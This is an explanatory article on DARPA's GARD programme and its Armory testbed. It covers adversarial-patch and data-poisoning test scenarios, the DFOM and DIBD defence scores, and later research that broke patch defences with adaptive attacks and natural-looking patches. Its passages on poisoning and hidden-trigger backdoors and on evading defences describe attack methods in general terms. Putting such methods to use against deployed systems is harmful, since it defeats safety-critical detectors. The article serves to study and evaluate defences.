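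In a footnote to the 2018 paper, co-author Ian Goodfellow partly defended the research it criticised. He argued that studying small changes can be useful basic research if it reveals how deep networks work, and that it may matter for security later. This argument suits GARD better than the tank example does, since DARPA also called its programme basic research. But Goodfellow had helped introduce the small-change problem as a toy version of a harder one, hoping that solutions would carry over, and the paper reports that so far they had not. The best defences were trained directly on the toy problem and failed against other kinds of attack.

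## How GARD tested a defence and scored it

GARD's tests ran on Armory, a software testbed from Two Six Technologies that runs models, attacks and defences together and records the results. Researchers could change only the defence and keep everything else constant, which made results from different teams easier to compare. In December 2021, DARPA announced the public release of Armory, along with datasets and training materials. Draper wanted to follow the example of cryptography, which had improved because outsiders could try to break its products.

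### One test from start to finish

Every test starts from a configuration file, a short text file that lists the dataset, model, attack, defence and metrics, with the settings for each. The researcher starts the test with a single command. According to Armory's introduction for users, the software then opens a container, runs the whole test inside it and saves the results in a folder. A container is a sealed software environment with its own copies of the programs it needs, so two laboratories that run the same file should get much the same result. To test another defence, a researcher changes only the defence entry in the file.

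In one of GARD's tests, a patch attacks an object detector that views a simulated street through two cameras. One camera records colour and the other records depth, the distance to each point in the scene. The test goes as follows:

1. Armory loads the images. Each comes with a list of the objects in it and the position of a green panel, where the attacker may put a patch.
2. It loads a trained detector. This one is a Faster R-CNN, a common type that first picks out regions that might contain an object and then names what is in each.
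3. It attaches the defence, if the file specifies one.
4. It runs the detector on the images before the attack and compares the answers with the list of objects.
5. The attack designs a patch for each image by optimisation, in many small steps.
6. Armory runs the detector on the attacked images and records the same metrics again.

Armory's *Scenarios* documentation gives a threat model for each type of test. In the street test, the attacker wants the detector to perform badly and does not have to work in real time. The patch must fit the green panel, and the attacker has to alter both the colour image and the depth image. Other scenarios cover speaker identification, speech recognition, action recognition in video and satellite image classification.

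Many of the attacks come from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART), an open library of attacks and defences that IBM developed outside GARD. The programme then paid to extend it, and Draper said in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *DARPA's New Public Tools Teach AI Developers to Defend Against Attacks* that GARD had "made it better". Armory requires every attack and defence to follow ART's format. An attack can then obtain any model's outputs and gradients in the same way, and researchers can test one attack against many defences.

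One configuration file in Armory's code repository, for example, sets up an attack called Robust DPatch on a detector for satellite images. The attack has 200 steps to design a 50-by-50-pixel patch. At each step it averages over ten random variations, including changes in brightness, so that the patch does not depend on one exact level of light. The entry for the defence is empty because a second file runs the same attack with a defence in place.

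Armory's usual baseline defence for images is JPEG compression, the ordinary method of shrinking photo files. Compression discards fine detail that people hardly notice, and the defender hopes it also discards the detail the attack depends on. JPEG compression takes little compute, requires no retraining, and is much simpler than adversarial training, DARPA's own example of a baseline.

In poisoning tests, the attack comes before training. Armory alters a chosen share of the training data, trains a model on it, and then measures the model's accuracy on ordinary data and how often the attack succeeds. In one audio test, the trigger is the sound of clapping and the poisoned share ranges from 0 to 30%. Several of the baseline defences are filters that try to remove the poisoned examples before training. Armory also includes two artificial filters for comparison. One removes exactly the poisoned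 examples, which shows the best any filter could do, and the other removes examples at random, which shows how much a filter could achieve by luck.

DARPA planned seven reviews before the programme's final delivery, about one every six months, and Armory's configuration folders carry evaluation numbers up to seven.

### Printed patches, green screens and simulated streets

How much a patch test shows about the real world depends on how the patch gets into the picture. The most direct method is to print the patch, place it in a real scene and photograph it. *APRICOT*, by Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, contains more than 1,000 photographs of printed patches in public places, taken at various distances, angles and light levels. They designed the patches against three detectors trained on COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs of everyday objects. Each patch was meant to make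 a detector report a particular object that was not there. The project's website, MITRE's *APRICOT*, lists 60 patches. Armory sets aside 138 of the photographs for developing defences and 873 for testing them, according to its *Adversarial Datasets*.

*Synthetic Dataset Generation for Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Liu, Singh and colleagues, 2022), a GARD-funded paper from Intel and MITRE, described APRICOT's drawbacks. Some objects in the photographs have no labels, the pictures are in colour only, and taking more is slow. The most serious drawback is that the patches are fixed. They were designed to attack three undefended detectors, so a new defence never faces a patch designed to beat it.

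Not every patch works against every detector. When Armory's developers ran all the test photographs through an undefended detector, it identified the patches as the objects they imitated with an average precision of only 5.7%, which leaves a defence little to correct. APRICOT also has no photographs of the same scenes without the patches, so testers cannot measure the pre-attack accuracy that DARPA's main score requires.

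MITRE's next dataset, Dynamic APRICOT or DAPRICOT, replaced the printed patches with green panels, which mark where the attacker's pattern will go, like a green screen in film-making. Since the pattern is not fixed in advance, each attack can design a patch for the model and defence being tested. DAPRICOT has 15 scenes, each with panels of three shapes, seen from three distances, three heights and three camera angles, which makes 1,215 images. Armory groups the images in threes, so that each test example shows the same panel from three angles.

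A patch pasted straight onto the panel would look wrong because it would have the same brightness in sun and shade. DAPRICOT therefore measures how the scene's lighting has changed the panel's colours and applies the same change to the patch before inserting it. Liu and colleagues found that the result looked more realistic than plain pasting but still had visible flaws. The method works only for flat patches, not for patterns wrapped around solid objects such as cars.

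Their own solution was to render the patch in CARLA, an open driving simulator that can generate streets with traffic, pedestrians and weather. Their tool places a green panel in the scene, then applies the adversarial pattern to it as a surface texture. CARLA renders the pattern with the rest of the scene, so it has natural shadows and reflections. The method also works on solid objects such as cars, which would need repainting for each attempt in a physical test. In one demonstration, they covered a simulated Tesla in an adversarial pattern and the detector classified it as an orange.

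A simulator can also supply colour and depth images from exactly the same position, which is hard to do with real cameras, and it lets researchers change one condition at a time. Liu and colleagues used one to test a defence that removes a patch by masking out the background. It worked while the camera stood still but mostly failed when the camera moved slightly, because it relied on the background staying the same. A second defence, which looked for regions with unnatural colours or too much fine detail, had been trained on low-resolution images. On a high-resolution image, it marked the wrong place or raised false alarms. These are single demonstrations rather than measured failure rates, but they show how a defence can depend on a test condition that nobody had recognised as one.

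Armory's CARLA datasets are a compromise between the two methods. They use stored images rather than a running simulator, but each image has a green panel and a record of the lighting, which Armory uses to fit a new patch into the picture. One set shows streets from ground level, and another shows them from overhead, much as a drone would. The datasets also include videos for testing software that tracks pedestrians.

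How a patch is inserted into an image affects the scores. Liu and colleagues argue that attacks on the pixels of a finished image are often too powerful, because they avoid the lighting, angles and sensor noise that affect a real patch. A defence tested that way may look worse than it would in practice. But a simulated test may miss problems that a real camera would reveal. The detectors in the CARLA tests were trained on CARLA images, so their scores do not measure how well a detector trained on images of real streets would perform.

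### Practising on broken defences

Researchers need to know how to attack a defence properly before better data can help them. DARPA noted that developers often believed a defence would work against a range of attacks, only to find that a minor change defeated it. Google Research therefore contributed a self-study repository of what DARPA called "test dummies", which are defences that nobody would use in practice. Each represents a common idea in the field, and its creators know it is broken.

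The researcher's task is to evaluate the dummy and discover why it fails. Because the answer is known, the exercise also tests the researcher. If an attack fails against a defence known to be broken, the attack must be at fault, whereas a new defence might have withstood it. Draper said the aim was to help people understand "how their ideas really work" and avoid common mistakes.

### DARPA's two scores

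DARPA's solicitation also laid down how to turn test results into scores. A defended model's accuracy under attack is not enough, because it depends on how accurate the model was to begin with and how much harm the attack could do. DARPA therefore used four measurements:

- N is the model's accuracy with no attack and no defence.
- P is its accuracy under attack with no defence.
- B is its accuracy under attack with a baseline defence, meaning an existing method.
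- M is its accuracy under attack with the new defence.

Two scores follow from these, the Defense Figure of Merit (DFOM) and the Defense Improvement over Baseline Defense (DIBD):

$$\text{DFOM} = \frac{M-P}{N-P} \qquad\qquad \text{DIBD} = \frac{M-P}{B-P}$$

The difference N − P is the accuracy lost to the attack, and M − P is the part the new defence recovers. DFOM is the share of that loss the defence recovers. A score of 1 means the defence restores the original accuracy, 0 means it recovers nothing, and a negative score means it lowers accuracy further. DIBD compares this recovery with the baseline's, and a value above 1 means the new defence is better.

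Suppose a model is 90% accurate normally and 10% accurate under attack. An existing defence, used as the baseline, raises accuracy under attack to 30%, and a new one raises it to 70%. The new defence recovers 60 of the 80 points lost, so its DFOM is 0.75. The baseline recovers 20 points, so the DIBD is 60/20, or 3. In Armory this takes three runs: one without a defence, which gives both N and P, and one with each defence.

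DARPA set targets for both scores in each phase.

| Phase | Images (DFOM / DIBD) | Sound and video (DFOM / DIBD) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.3 / 1.3 | above 0.3 / 1.3 |
| 2 | above 0.7 / 2 | above 0.7 / 10 |
| 3 | above 0.95 / 3 | above 0.95 / 100 |

The DFOM targets are demanding but easy to understand. By the end, a defence had to recover more than 95% of what the attack had destroyed. The DIBD targets are stranger, as becomes clear after dividing the top and bottom of the formula by N − P:

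$$\text{DIBD} = \frac{(M-P)/(N-P)}{(B-P)/(N-P)} = \frac{\text{DFOM of the new defence}}{\text{DFOM of the baseline}}$$

A perfect defence has a DFOM of 1. DFOM can exceed 1 only if the defended model does better under attack than the undefended model does without one. Except in that case, the highest possible DIBD is 1 divided by the baseline's DFOM, so a DIBD above 100 is possible only if the baseline recovers less than 1% of the loss. In the example above, that is less than 0.8 of the 80 lost points. If the baseline recovered 4 points, a perfect defence would have a DIBD of 20.

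The final target for sound and video thus depended at least as much on the weakness of existing defences as on the quality of GARD's. DARPA may have expected existing defences to be nearly useless, since it noted that researchers had published no physical attacks or defences for audio. But the testbed team chose and implemented the baselines, and stronger ones could have made the target impossible for any defence to meet. For images the same reasoning gives a more sensible limit, because a DIBD above 3 requires a baseline that recovers less than a third of the loss.

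DIBD also fails as a measure when the baseline defence has no effect. On DAPRICOT, for instance, the stronger of Armory's two attacks succeeded 99% of the time both with and without JPEG compression, so B equals P and the formula divides by zero. When the baseline has only a slight effect, a mediocre defence can get a very high DIBD. DARPA still preferred DIBD for comparing results across scenarios, because some scenarios are harder to defend than others and a baseline tested in the same scenario faces the same difficulty.

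Both scores vary with the sample of inputs, so DARPA asked for histograms rather than single figures. It also wanted the targets to be "in the 90th percentile" of the results from random samples. It presumably meant that a defence should reach the target in nine samples out of ten, but the literal wording could mean only one in ten, which is a far easier test.

Neither formula includes the defended model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, although Gilmer and colleagues had found that a loss of this accuracy was the main drawback of many defences. Armory records this figure, so a tester can check it separately.

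Besides the two scores, DARPA planned to record how much access an attack required, how many queries or poisoned examples it used, what kinds of error the defence made, and how much time, computing power and energy the defence consumed. A defence that exceeded its target might still need too many resources to be practical. Each scenario could weight these factors differently.

### A worked example

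Armory's *CARLA Object Detection Baseline Evaluations* gives the street test's results for colour and depth images together, under two attacks on the same detector. DARPA's formulas use accuracy, but a detector can miss objects, mislabel them or report ones that aren't there, so mean average precision replaces accuracy. The tester ranks the detections by confidence, then measures what share of them are right and what share of the real objects they cover. These measurements give an average precision for each type of object, and the mean across all types is the final score, which is 1 for a perfect detector.

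| | Robust DPatch | Adversarial Patch |
|---|---|---|
| No attack, no defence (N) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Attack, no defence (P) | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| Attack, baseline defence (M) | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Lost to the attack (N − P) | 0.09 | 0.40 |
| Recovered by the defence (M − P) | 0.08 | 0.07 |
| DFOM | 0.89 | 0.18 |

Armory's documentation names JPEG compression as the baseline defence for this scenario. Using it in the formula in place of a new defence gives a score of about 0.89 against Robust DPatch and about 0.18 against Adversarial Patch. The target for Phase 2, when DARPA planned to introduce depth images, was 0.7. JPEG compression would easily meet that target against Robust DPatch but fall far short against Adversarial Patch, even though it recovered almost the same amount of precision against both attacks.

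JPEG compression may not have been the whole of this defence. Armory has no defended result for Adversarial Patch in the colour-only test, because the attack could not compute gradients through the JPEG step, but it does have one for colour and depth together. The code repository also contains a second version of the colour-and-depth detector, labelled "robust fusion", which may have produced the defended figures, though this would not change the arithmetic.

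The test set has only 20 images, so the results are rough. Rounding also makes the DFOM very uncertain when an attack does little harm. Armory gives precision to two decimal places, so the DFOM for Robust DPatch could be anywhere between about 0.78 and 1. For Adversarial Patch, which causes a larger loss, the range is only 0.15 to 0.20. With 20 images, the "90th percentile" that DARPA wanted would depend on only two of them. Armory's description of an earlier version of the set lists 30 images, with patches that cover at most 1% of the picture.

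The score also depends on the metric. Under Adversarial Patch, the undefended detector reported about 23 nonexistent objects per image, up from one before the attack. The defence reduced this to about 14. The share of real objects found and named correctly fell from 94% to 75% under attack, and the defence raised it to 83%. Either measure gives a DFOM of about 0.4, which would meet DARPA's Phase 1 target of 0.3, whereas mean average precision gives only 0.18. A single score cannot serve both a car maker, who might worry most about missed pedestrians, and an intelligence analyst, who might worry most about false reports of vehicles.

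A weak attack makes a defence score well on DFOM but makes it almost impossible to score well on DIBD. If this defence is the baseline, a perfect new defence against Robust DPatch would recover 0.09 where the baseline recovers 0.08. Its DIBD would be about 1.1, below even the Phase 1 target of 1.3. Against Adversarial Patch, a perfect defence could reach 5.7.

### Why the attack decides the score

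The two columns of the example differ only in how well each attack searched for a harmful pattern. The defence, the images and the attacker's limits were the same. Both attacks could use the same green panels and shift the recorded depth by up to three metres. That limit is generous, since a flat printed sheet could not change its apparent distance by that much.

Armory's version of Adversarial Patch, unlike its version of Robust DPatch, can compute gradients through the step that fits the patch into the scene and adjusts its colours. These gradients indicate more accurately how each change to the pattern will affect the detector. In 1,000 steps, Adversarial Patch did more than four times as much damage to the undefended detector as Robust DPatch did in 2,000.

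Testing with Robust DPatch alone would have made the defence look much stronger than it was. The defended detector scored 0.89 both without an attack and under Robust DPatch, but patterns produced by Adversarial Patch within the same limits reduced the score to 0.57.

An attack may not find the worst patch that the threat model allows, so the measured M can be too high but, apart from sampling error, never too low. If M is too high, the DFOM for a given N and P is too. The 0.57 is only an upper limit, and an attack designed specifically against this defence might lower it.

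DARPA was aware of part of this problem. It warned that testers could game another quantity, N − M, by using a weak attack. N − M is the accuracy still missing with the defence in place, so it is small when the attack does almost nothing. DFOM corrects for that by dividing by the harm done to the undefended model. But it does not correct for an attack that is strong against the undefended model and weak against the defended one, which tends to happen when the attacker ignores the defence. In Armory's early baseline for aerial photographs, the testers made adversarial examples against the undefended model and showed them to the defended one, and JPEG compression appeared to raise the model's accuracy from 6% to 40%.

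An adaptive attack would account for the compression. JPEG's rounding masks the gradients, but an attacker can estimate them with a smooth approximation of the compression, use them to design the patch, and then test it against the real defence. Armory has tutorials on adaptive attacks, including one in which the attacker works on a proxy model instead of the defended one. Its developers were also right to leave the colour-only result for Adversarial Patch blank, because the attack could not get its gradients through the defence. The score would probably have been high, but it would have shown only that this attack was blocked.

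A DFOM of 0.95 would therefore be convincing only if someone who understood the defence had tried hard to beat it and failed. DARPA's additional metrics covered the attacker's access, queries and computing time, but not whether anyone had designed the attack for that particular defence.

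## What the tests and the funded research found

Armory's published results are baselines from ordinary trained models with no defence, or with a simple one such as compression. They show how serious the problem was, but not how well GARD's teams solved it. The best public evidence about the teams' own defences is in their published papers and in later work by researchers who attacked those defences.

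### What attacks did to undefended models

Object detection in overhead images degraded most. According to Armory's results, the Adversarial Patch attack cut a detector's mean average precision from 0.65 to 0.05 on 20 simulated images. The detector missed 80% of the real objects, up from 29%, and reported 56.1 nonexistent objects per image, up from 3.1. An analyst could hardly use such output even as a rough guide, because false detections would far outnumber the few correct ones. On another set of 15 images, mean average precision fell from 0.60 to 0.04.

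None of the models in this table had a defence.

| Test | Size | Measure | No attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Street images, colour | 20 images | mean average precision | 0.79 | 0.38 |
| Overhead images, colour | 20 images | mean average precision | 0.65 | 0.05 |
| One pedestrian in video | 20 videos | overlap | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Several pedestrians in video | 20 videos | tracking score | 0.55 | 0.32 |
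| Speech recognition | 100 recordings | word error rate (lower is better) | 0.10 | 0.46 |

In the single-pedestrian test, the model draws a box around a walking person in each frame. Overlap is the area this box shares with the correct box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Armory's *CARLA Video Tracking Baseline Evaluation* also gives results with video compression as a defence. Compression raised overlap under attack only from 0.15 to 0.17, and lowered overlap without an attack from 0.52 to 0.45.

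When there are several pedestrians, the software has to find them and keep track of who is who from frame to frame. The tracking score combines both abilities. Armory's *CARLA MOT Baseline Evaluations* reports that the patch mainly reduced the software's ability to find people. Accuracy at finding them fell from 0.49 to 0.18, while accuracy at telling them apart fell only from 0.62 to 0.57.

JPEG compression made tracking worse in this test. With no attack, it lowered the tracking score from 0.55 to 0.42, a larger drop than the weaker of the two attacks, Robust DPatch, caused on its own (to 0.48). The attack and compression together lowered the score to 0.34. On DARPA's DFOM measure, this defence scores about −2. A harmful baseline also makes DARPA's other score, DIBD, misleading, because B − P becomes negative and a new defence that helps gets a negative score.

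The baseline model for speech was Deep Speech 2. The word error rate is the number of word replacements, insertions and deletions needed to correct a transcript, divided by the number of words spoken. Armory's *Audio ASR Baseline Evaluation* gives a rate of 10% without an attack and 46% when the attacker added noise with a hundredth of the speech's power. Noise a hundred times weaker than that still produced a rate of 33%. MP3 compression, the baseline defence, made both figures slightly worse.

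But word error rates can understate the harm. In another test, the attacker tried to reverse the meaning of a sentence by changing a few key words, such as turning "he is a good person" into "he is a bad person". That changes only one word in five, an error rate of 20%. The louder attack produced a transcript that contradicted the speaker in 98 of 100 recordings, compared with five without an attack. For the quietest version the number was 53, and here MP3 compression did help, reducing it to 34.

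Another attack, meant to be inaudible, tried to make the model transcribe a phrase chosen by the attacker. Armory's error rate for this attack apparently counts differences from that phrase, so a low rate here means the attack worked. The rate was 63% when the attack's first stage ran for 100 steps and 11% when it ran for 400.

### Why depth data helped only sometimes

DARPA expected extra sensors to help the defender. Armory ran its detection tests with colour images alone and with colour and depth together. The table shows how much each attack reduced an undefended detector's mean average precision.

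| Test | Attack | Lost, colour only | Lost, colour and depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Street, 20 images | Adversarial Patch | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| Street, 20 images | Robust DPatch | 0.07 | 0.09 |
| Overhead, 20 images | Adversarial Patch | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| Overhead, 20 images | Robust DPatch | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| Overhead, 15 images | Adversarial Patch | 0.56 | 0.39 |

Adding depth data raised the detector's precision on ordinary street-level images from 0.79 to 0.90 but made it no more robust. The stronger attack lowered precision by about 0.4 with or without depth data. On ordinary overhead images, depth data made almost no difference to precision. It cut the damage from Robust DPatch by two thirds in the overhead tests, but helped much less against Adversarial Patch.

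The threat model is probably the main reason. In the tests on 20 images, the attacker had the same three metres of leeway in the depth image as in the worked example, which was enough to manipulate that image too. Adversarial Patch, the better search method, could apparently exploit both images in overhead views, but Robust DPatch could not.

In the 15-image test, the attacker could shift the depth by only three centimetres, which is closer to what a printed sheet could do. After the attack, the detector with depth data had a precision of 0.19, compared with 0.04 for colour alone. Depth data helped when the attacker could barely change it, but the attack still removed two thirds of the detector's precision, presumably because the detector still relied heavily on colour. This test is only roughly comparable with the others because the images differed and the attack changed the depth image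 in much smaller steps.

An extra sensor protects a model only to the extent that the attacker cannot falsify its readings and the model uses them well. Armory's defence for the combined detector did not provide that protection. From overhead, it recovered only 0.02 of the 0.52 that Adversarial Patch had removed.

### Poisoned training data

The poisoning attacks in Armory's tests vary greatly in sophistication. The crudest adds a trigger to some training images and changes their labels, which anyone who checked the labels could notice. In a clean-label attack, the labels stay correct and the attacker alters the images too slightly for people to see. Witches' Brew, a clean-label attack that needs no trigger, alters training images so that training on them pushes the model towards a wrong answer on a few test images chosen in advance. Sleeper Agent uses a similar technique to plant a hidden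 trigger, and the attacker can prepare the poisoned images on a substitute model without knowing the real model's design.

The danger of these attacks depends on how the victim trains the model. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, by Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, compared several attacks on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. Their group at the University of Maryland included Goldstein and Dickerson from the GARD project. In one set of tests, the victim adapted an existing model instead of training a new one. An attack called Bullseye Polytope succeeded 85% of the time if the attacker knew that model, but only 8.5% of the time otherwise.

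Against victims who trained from scratch, the same attack succeeded about 2% of the time. Witches' Brew did best, averaging 26%, but its success ranged from 8% to 45% depending on the network's design. A defence tested only against an attack that nearly always fails would appear highly effective. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), a survey whose contributors received funding from GARD and QED, found that the field still lacked controlled comparisons and named new benchmarks as future work.

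Some defences against poisoning avoid this problem because they come with a proof. Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi, also at Maryland, developed one called deep partition aggregation. The developer divides the training data into, say, 100 separate parts, trains a model on each part and lets the models vote. A poisoned example is in only one part, so it can change only one vote. If 60 models vote for "stop sign" and 40 for "speed limit", the attacker needs at least ten poisoned examples to force even a tie, however they are designed. The method reduces accuracy, since each model learns from only 1% of the data. With Wenxiao Wang, they later refined it by building overlapping training sets from smaller pieces, in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022).

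The same three researchers then proposed a limit on what any defence could achieve. Suppose a model needs n clean examples to learn a task accurately, and the training set contains N examples. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), the best possible defence can tolerate a number of poisoned examples proportional to N/n. If a task takes 5,000 clean examples to learn, a training set of 50,000 might survive something like ten poisoned ones. The researchers proved this only for particular cases, but it is close to the kind of calculation that Draper had wanted from theory.

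### Two GARD-funded defences that erase the patch

Proofs of this kind are harder to get for object detectors, and two GARD teams took a more practical approach to patches: find the patch, paint over it, and give the cleaned image to an ordinary detector. Liu, Levine and colleagues (2021), in *Segment and Complete*, described a version from Johns Hopkins University and Maryland. (This is Jiang Liu, not the Liu of the Intel paper on simulated patches.) It works as follows:

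1. A segmenter, which is a network that classifies every pixel, marks the pixels that seem to belong to a patch.
2. A shape-completion step compares the marked area with squares of several likely sizes in every position, and blacks out each square that matches closely enough.
3. The object detector, which needs no retraining, processes the blacked-out image.

The second step is guaranteed to black out the whole patch if the patch is a square of one of the expected sizes and the segmenter's errors cover less than a set fraction of the patch's area. But the segmenter is not guaranteed to be that accurate, so an attacker can try to fool both the segmenter and the detector.

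The team therefore also trained the segmenter on patches designed to fool it, and this contributed most of the robustness. On COCO, the collection of everyday photographs, an undefended detector had a mean average precision of 49.0% with no attack and 14.4% under an adaptive attack with patches of 100 by 100 pixels. A segmenter trained only on ready-made attacks raised the score under attack to 18.7%. The extra training raised it to 40.5%, and adding shape completion raised it to 44.0%.

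The test on real printed patches was less informative. Among 138 photographs from APRICOT, the defence cut the number on which the attack succeeded from 11 (7.97%) to three (2.17%).

*PatchZero* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2022), a GARD-funded paper from the University of Southern California, described a similar defence that also works for image and video classifiers. It fills the patch with the dataset's average colour instead of black and makes no assumption about the patch's shape. A version trained only on square patches worked on the diamonds, octagons and rectangles of Dynamic APRICOT. The attack cut the undefended detector's precision from 27.3% to zero. With PatchZero, precision under attack was 20.7%.

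PatchZero's training also has two stages. In the first, the patches attack only the classifier or detector. In the second, they attack the patch finder too, and the developers generate new patches at every step as the finder improves. Starting with the second stage would not work well, because an untrained finder gives the attack misleading gradients.

Neither paper reports DARPA's scores, but both give the figures needed to calculate DFOM, the share of an attack's damage that a defence undoes. In this table, "adaptive" attacks are designed to target the defence and "ordinary" attacks are not.

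| Defence and images | No attack | Attack, no defence | Ordinary attack, defended | Adaptive attack, defended | DFOM, ordinary / adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Segment and Complete, everyday photographs | 49.0% | 14.4% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 0.88 / 0.86 |
| Segment and Complete, overhead images | 27.2% | 5.3% | 23.2% | 22.1% | 0.82 / 0.77 |
| PatchZero, ImageNet | 81.6% | 14.4% | 75.6% | 55.5% | 0.91 / 0.61 |
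| PatchZero, aerial scenes | 92.9% | 3.0% | 87.5% | 81.2% | 0.94 / 0.87 |
| PatchZero, objects in photographs | 49.2% | 6.5% | 41.5% | 35.1% | 0.82 / 0.67 |

Every result would meet DARPA's Phase 2 target for images, a DFOM above 0.7, against ordinary attacks, and three of the five would meet it against adaptive attacks. None reaches the final target of 0.95. The results come from the teams' own experiments, and GARD's official scenarios may have been easier or harder.

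DIBD, which compares a defence with an existing one, depends almost entirely on the choice of baseline. PatchZero recovered 78.2 points of accuracy under adaptive attack on the aerial scenes. Compared with JPEG compression, which recovered 1.1 points, its DIBD was 71, above the Phase 3 target of 3. Compared with adversarial training, which recovered 68.8 points, its DIBD was 1.1, below even the Phase 1 target of 1.3. However, adversarial training lowered the model's accuracy on ordinary images by nine points, while PatchZero caused no measurable loss.

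DARPA has credited GARD with building "state-of-the-art defenses". The two papers support that claim for their time, in the usual sense that a method beats the alternatives it has been compared with. That is a weaker claim than saying a team met the programme's targets. Armory's result pages do not show whether any team did, because they list baselines and not the teams' scores.

The papers also do not show which of the two defences was better, although both teams belonged to a programme that had paid for a common testbed to make such comparisons easy. Xu and colleagues wrote that they could not compare PatchZero directly with Segment and Complete, because its developers had used other datasets and attack settings and had not released their code at the time. They also suspected that the adaptive attack in the Segment and Complete paper was weaker than their own, because it estimated gradients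 more crudely.

### Thirteen broken defences

The two teams tested their defences with adaptive attacks, a practice that was very rare for new defences in 2017 but nearly universal by 2020. But Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues showed in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) that passing a developer's own adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence works. They broke all thirteen of the recent defences they took from leading machine learning conferences, almost all of which had passed an adaptive test. Most of the defences added no robustness. Twelve of the thirteen development teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other did not reply.

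Two of the thirteen defences had a link to military research. Gunjan Verma and Ananthram Swami developed one that used error-correcting codes. Swami, an Army Research Laboratory scientist, had co-written the 2017 paper on black-box attacks. The other defence trained an ensemble of models that were meant to differ from one another, which was the idea DARPA was exploring in QED.

Developers had often tested a new defence with an adaptive attack that had beaten an earlier one, without redesigning the attack. Some attacks also used a poorly chosen loss function, which could reach its maximum while the model still gave the right answer. A third difficulty was gradient masking. A defence called k-Winners Take All, for example, keeps only the strongest signals in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input changes which signals survive, so the gradients are useless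 and an attacker has to query the model instead.

Tramèr and colleagues used only published techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the developers had tried. DARPA's rule against inventing attacks may therefore have weakened GARD's tests less than it seems, provided that testers could freely combine and adjust published methods.

"On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses" (2020) concluded that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, since no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen defences it examined. This is a serious problem for GARD, whose Armory software runs one attack against many defences. That is a good way to discover that a defence is bad, but to find out whether it is good, someone has to study how it works and try to break it, which can take far longer than running a configuration file.

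Tramèr and colleagues chose the thirteen defences to illustrate a variety of ideas, and all were meant to stop limited changes to an input, not patches. That the researchers broke all thirteen does not prove that every patch defence will fail, but it does mean that the figures in the adaptive columns of the table above are upper limits until outsiders have attacked the same defences.

### Patches that Segment and Complete had not seen

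The developers of Segment and Complete tested it on two attack methods missing from its training, and it held up well, with a precision above 40% on everyday photographs. But the patches these methods produced looked like coloured noise, as did those in its training set. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), a paper by outside researchers, used an image generator to make patches that resemble ordinary pictures, such as a dog or a cat, and found them natural enough to defeat the defence.

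A second group retrained the segmenter on patches from two known attacks and had similar trouble. In one test in *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023), the segmenter's F1 score was only 0.445. F1 combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of patches found, and a perfect detector scores 1. The segmenter raised very few false alarms. If practically all its alarms were correct, that score means it found fewer than a third of the patches.

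Jing, Wang and colleagues (2024) argued in *PAD* that such a segmenter relies on its training data and so is ineffective against types of patch absent from that data. In its solicitation, DARPA had criticised earlier defences for the same weakness, which GARD was supposed to remedy. PAD needs no examples of patches. It looks for regions whose content has little statistical connection with their surroundings, and for regions that change differently when the software compresses the image again, a sign that they came from another source. A general-purpose segmentation model then outlines the patch exactly.

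### Patch defence in 2025 and 2026

The fullest comparison so far is *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested 11 defences with 94 patches and 11 detectors, mostly at finding people. Averaged over the detectors, precision under attack was 30.7% with no defence, 60.9% with Segment and Complete and about 76% with the three best defences, including PAD. Segment and Complete was the fastest, at 44 milliseconds per image. PAD took about 30 seconds, far too slow for a vehicle or a live video feed.

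The averages include some near-total failures. A detector protected by Segment and Complete had a precision of only 4.2% against an "invisibility cloak" pattern that Goldstein, who led Maryland's GARD project, had published with others in 2020. After Zheng and colleagues retrained the defence on their own, more varied collection of patches, which did not include the cloak, the figure rose to 71.3%. The original training had therefore limited the method's performance. Retraining helped another defence, Ad-YOLO, much less, raising its precision against the same pattern from 18.3% to 22.4%.

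Natural-looking patches still got past most defences in 2025, but they did less damage than conspicuous ones. With no defence, detectors kept a precision of 71% to 73% against the two natural-looking types, compared with 34% to 44% against three more conspicuous types. The Segment and Complete defence had almost no effect on the natural-looking patches. It raised precision against the conspicuous patches only to between 49% and 59%, so an attacker would still have done better with one of those. A natural look mattered more if a person might also see the picture.

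Adaptive attacks changed the ranking. Zheng and colleagues found that these attacks could easily bypass Segment and Complete, while PAD largely withstood them. They attributed PAD's resilience to its large segmentation model, which makes gradients hard to optimise, and made a similar point about a defence that relies on randomness. But hard-to-use gradients also protected k-Winners Take All until someone found a way round them. PAD may be robust, or a better attack may yet defeat it.

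Printed patches were somewhat easier to defend against. Zheng and colleagues photographed 30 of them with a phone, in 540 frames, and found that the patches lost much of their effect with distance and in bright light. Defences struggled most when the camera faced the patch nearly head-on. PAD did worse on printed patches than in the digital tests because it tended to mistake people for patches and erase them, which hid them from the detector as an attacker would want.

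Defences with proofs have also advanced, but only under strict assumptions about the number and size of patches. In a test with one patch, ObjectSeeker, the better of the two that Zheng and colleagues tried, reached a precision of about 70%, compared with more than 85% for the best unproven defences. The attack was not adaptive, so the comparison does not reflect ObjectSeeker's main advantage.

Overhead detection, the worst of Armory's baselines, remains difficult. *ARMOR* (Wang, Lau and colleagues, 2026) described the defence of aerial detectors as understudied. The team included researchers from Georgia Tech, Intel's partner in GARD. In their scenario, a driver hides a car from an overhead camera by putting a printed patch on its roof. The defender has fewer than 1,000 labelled images, because people must label them by hand for each site.

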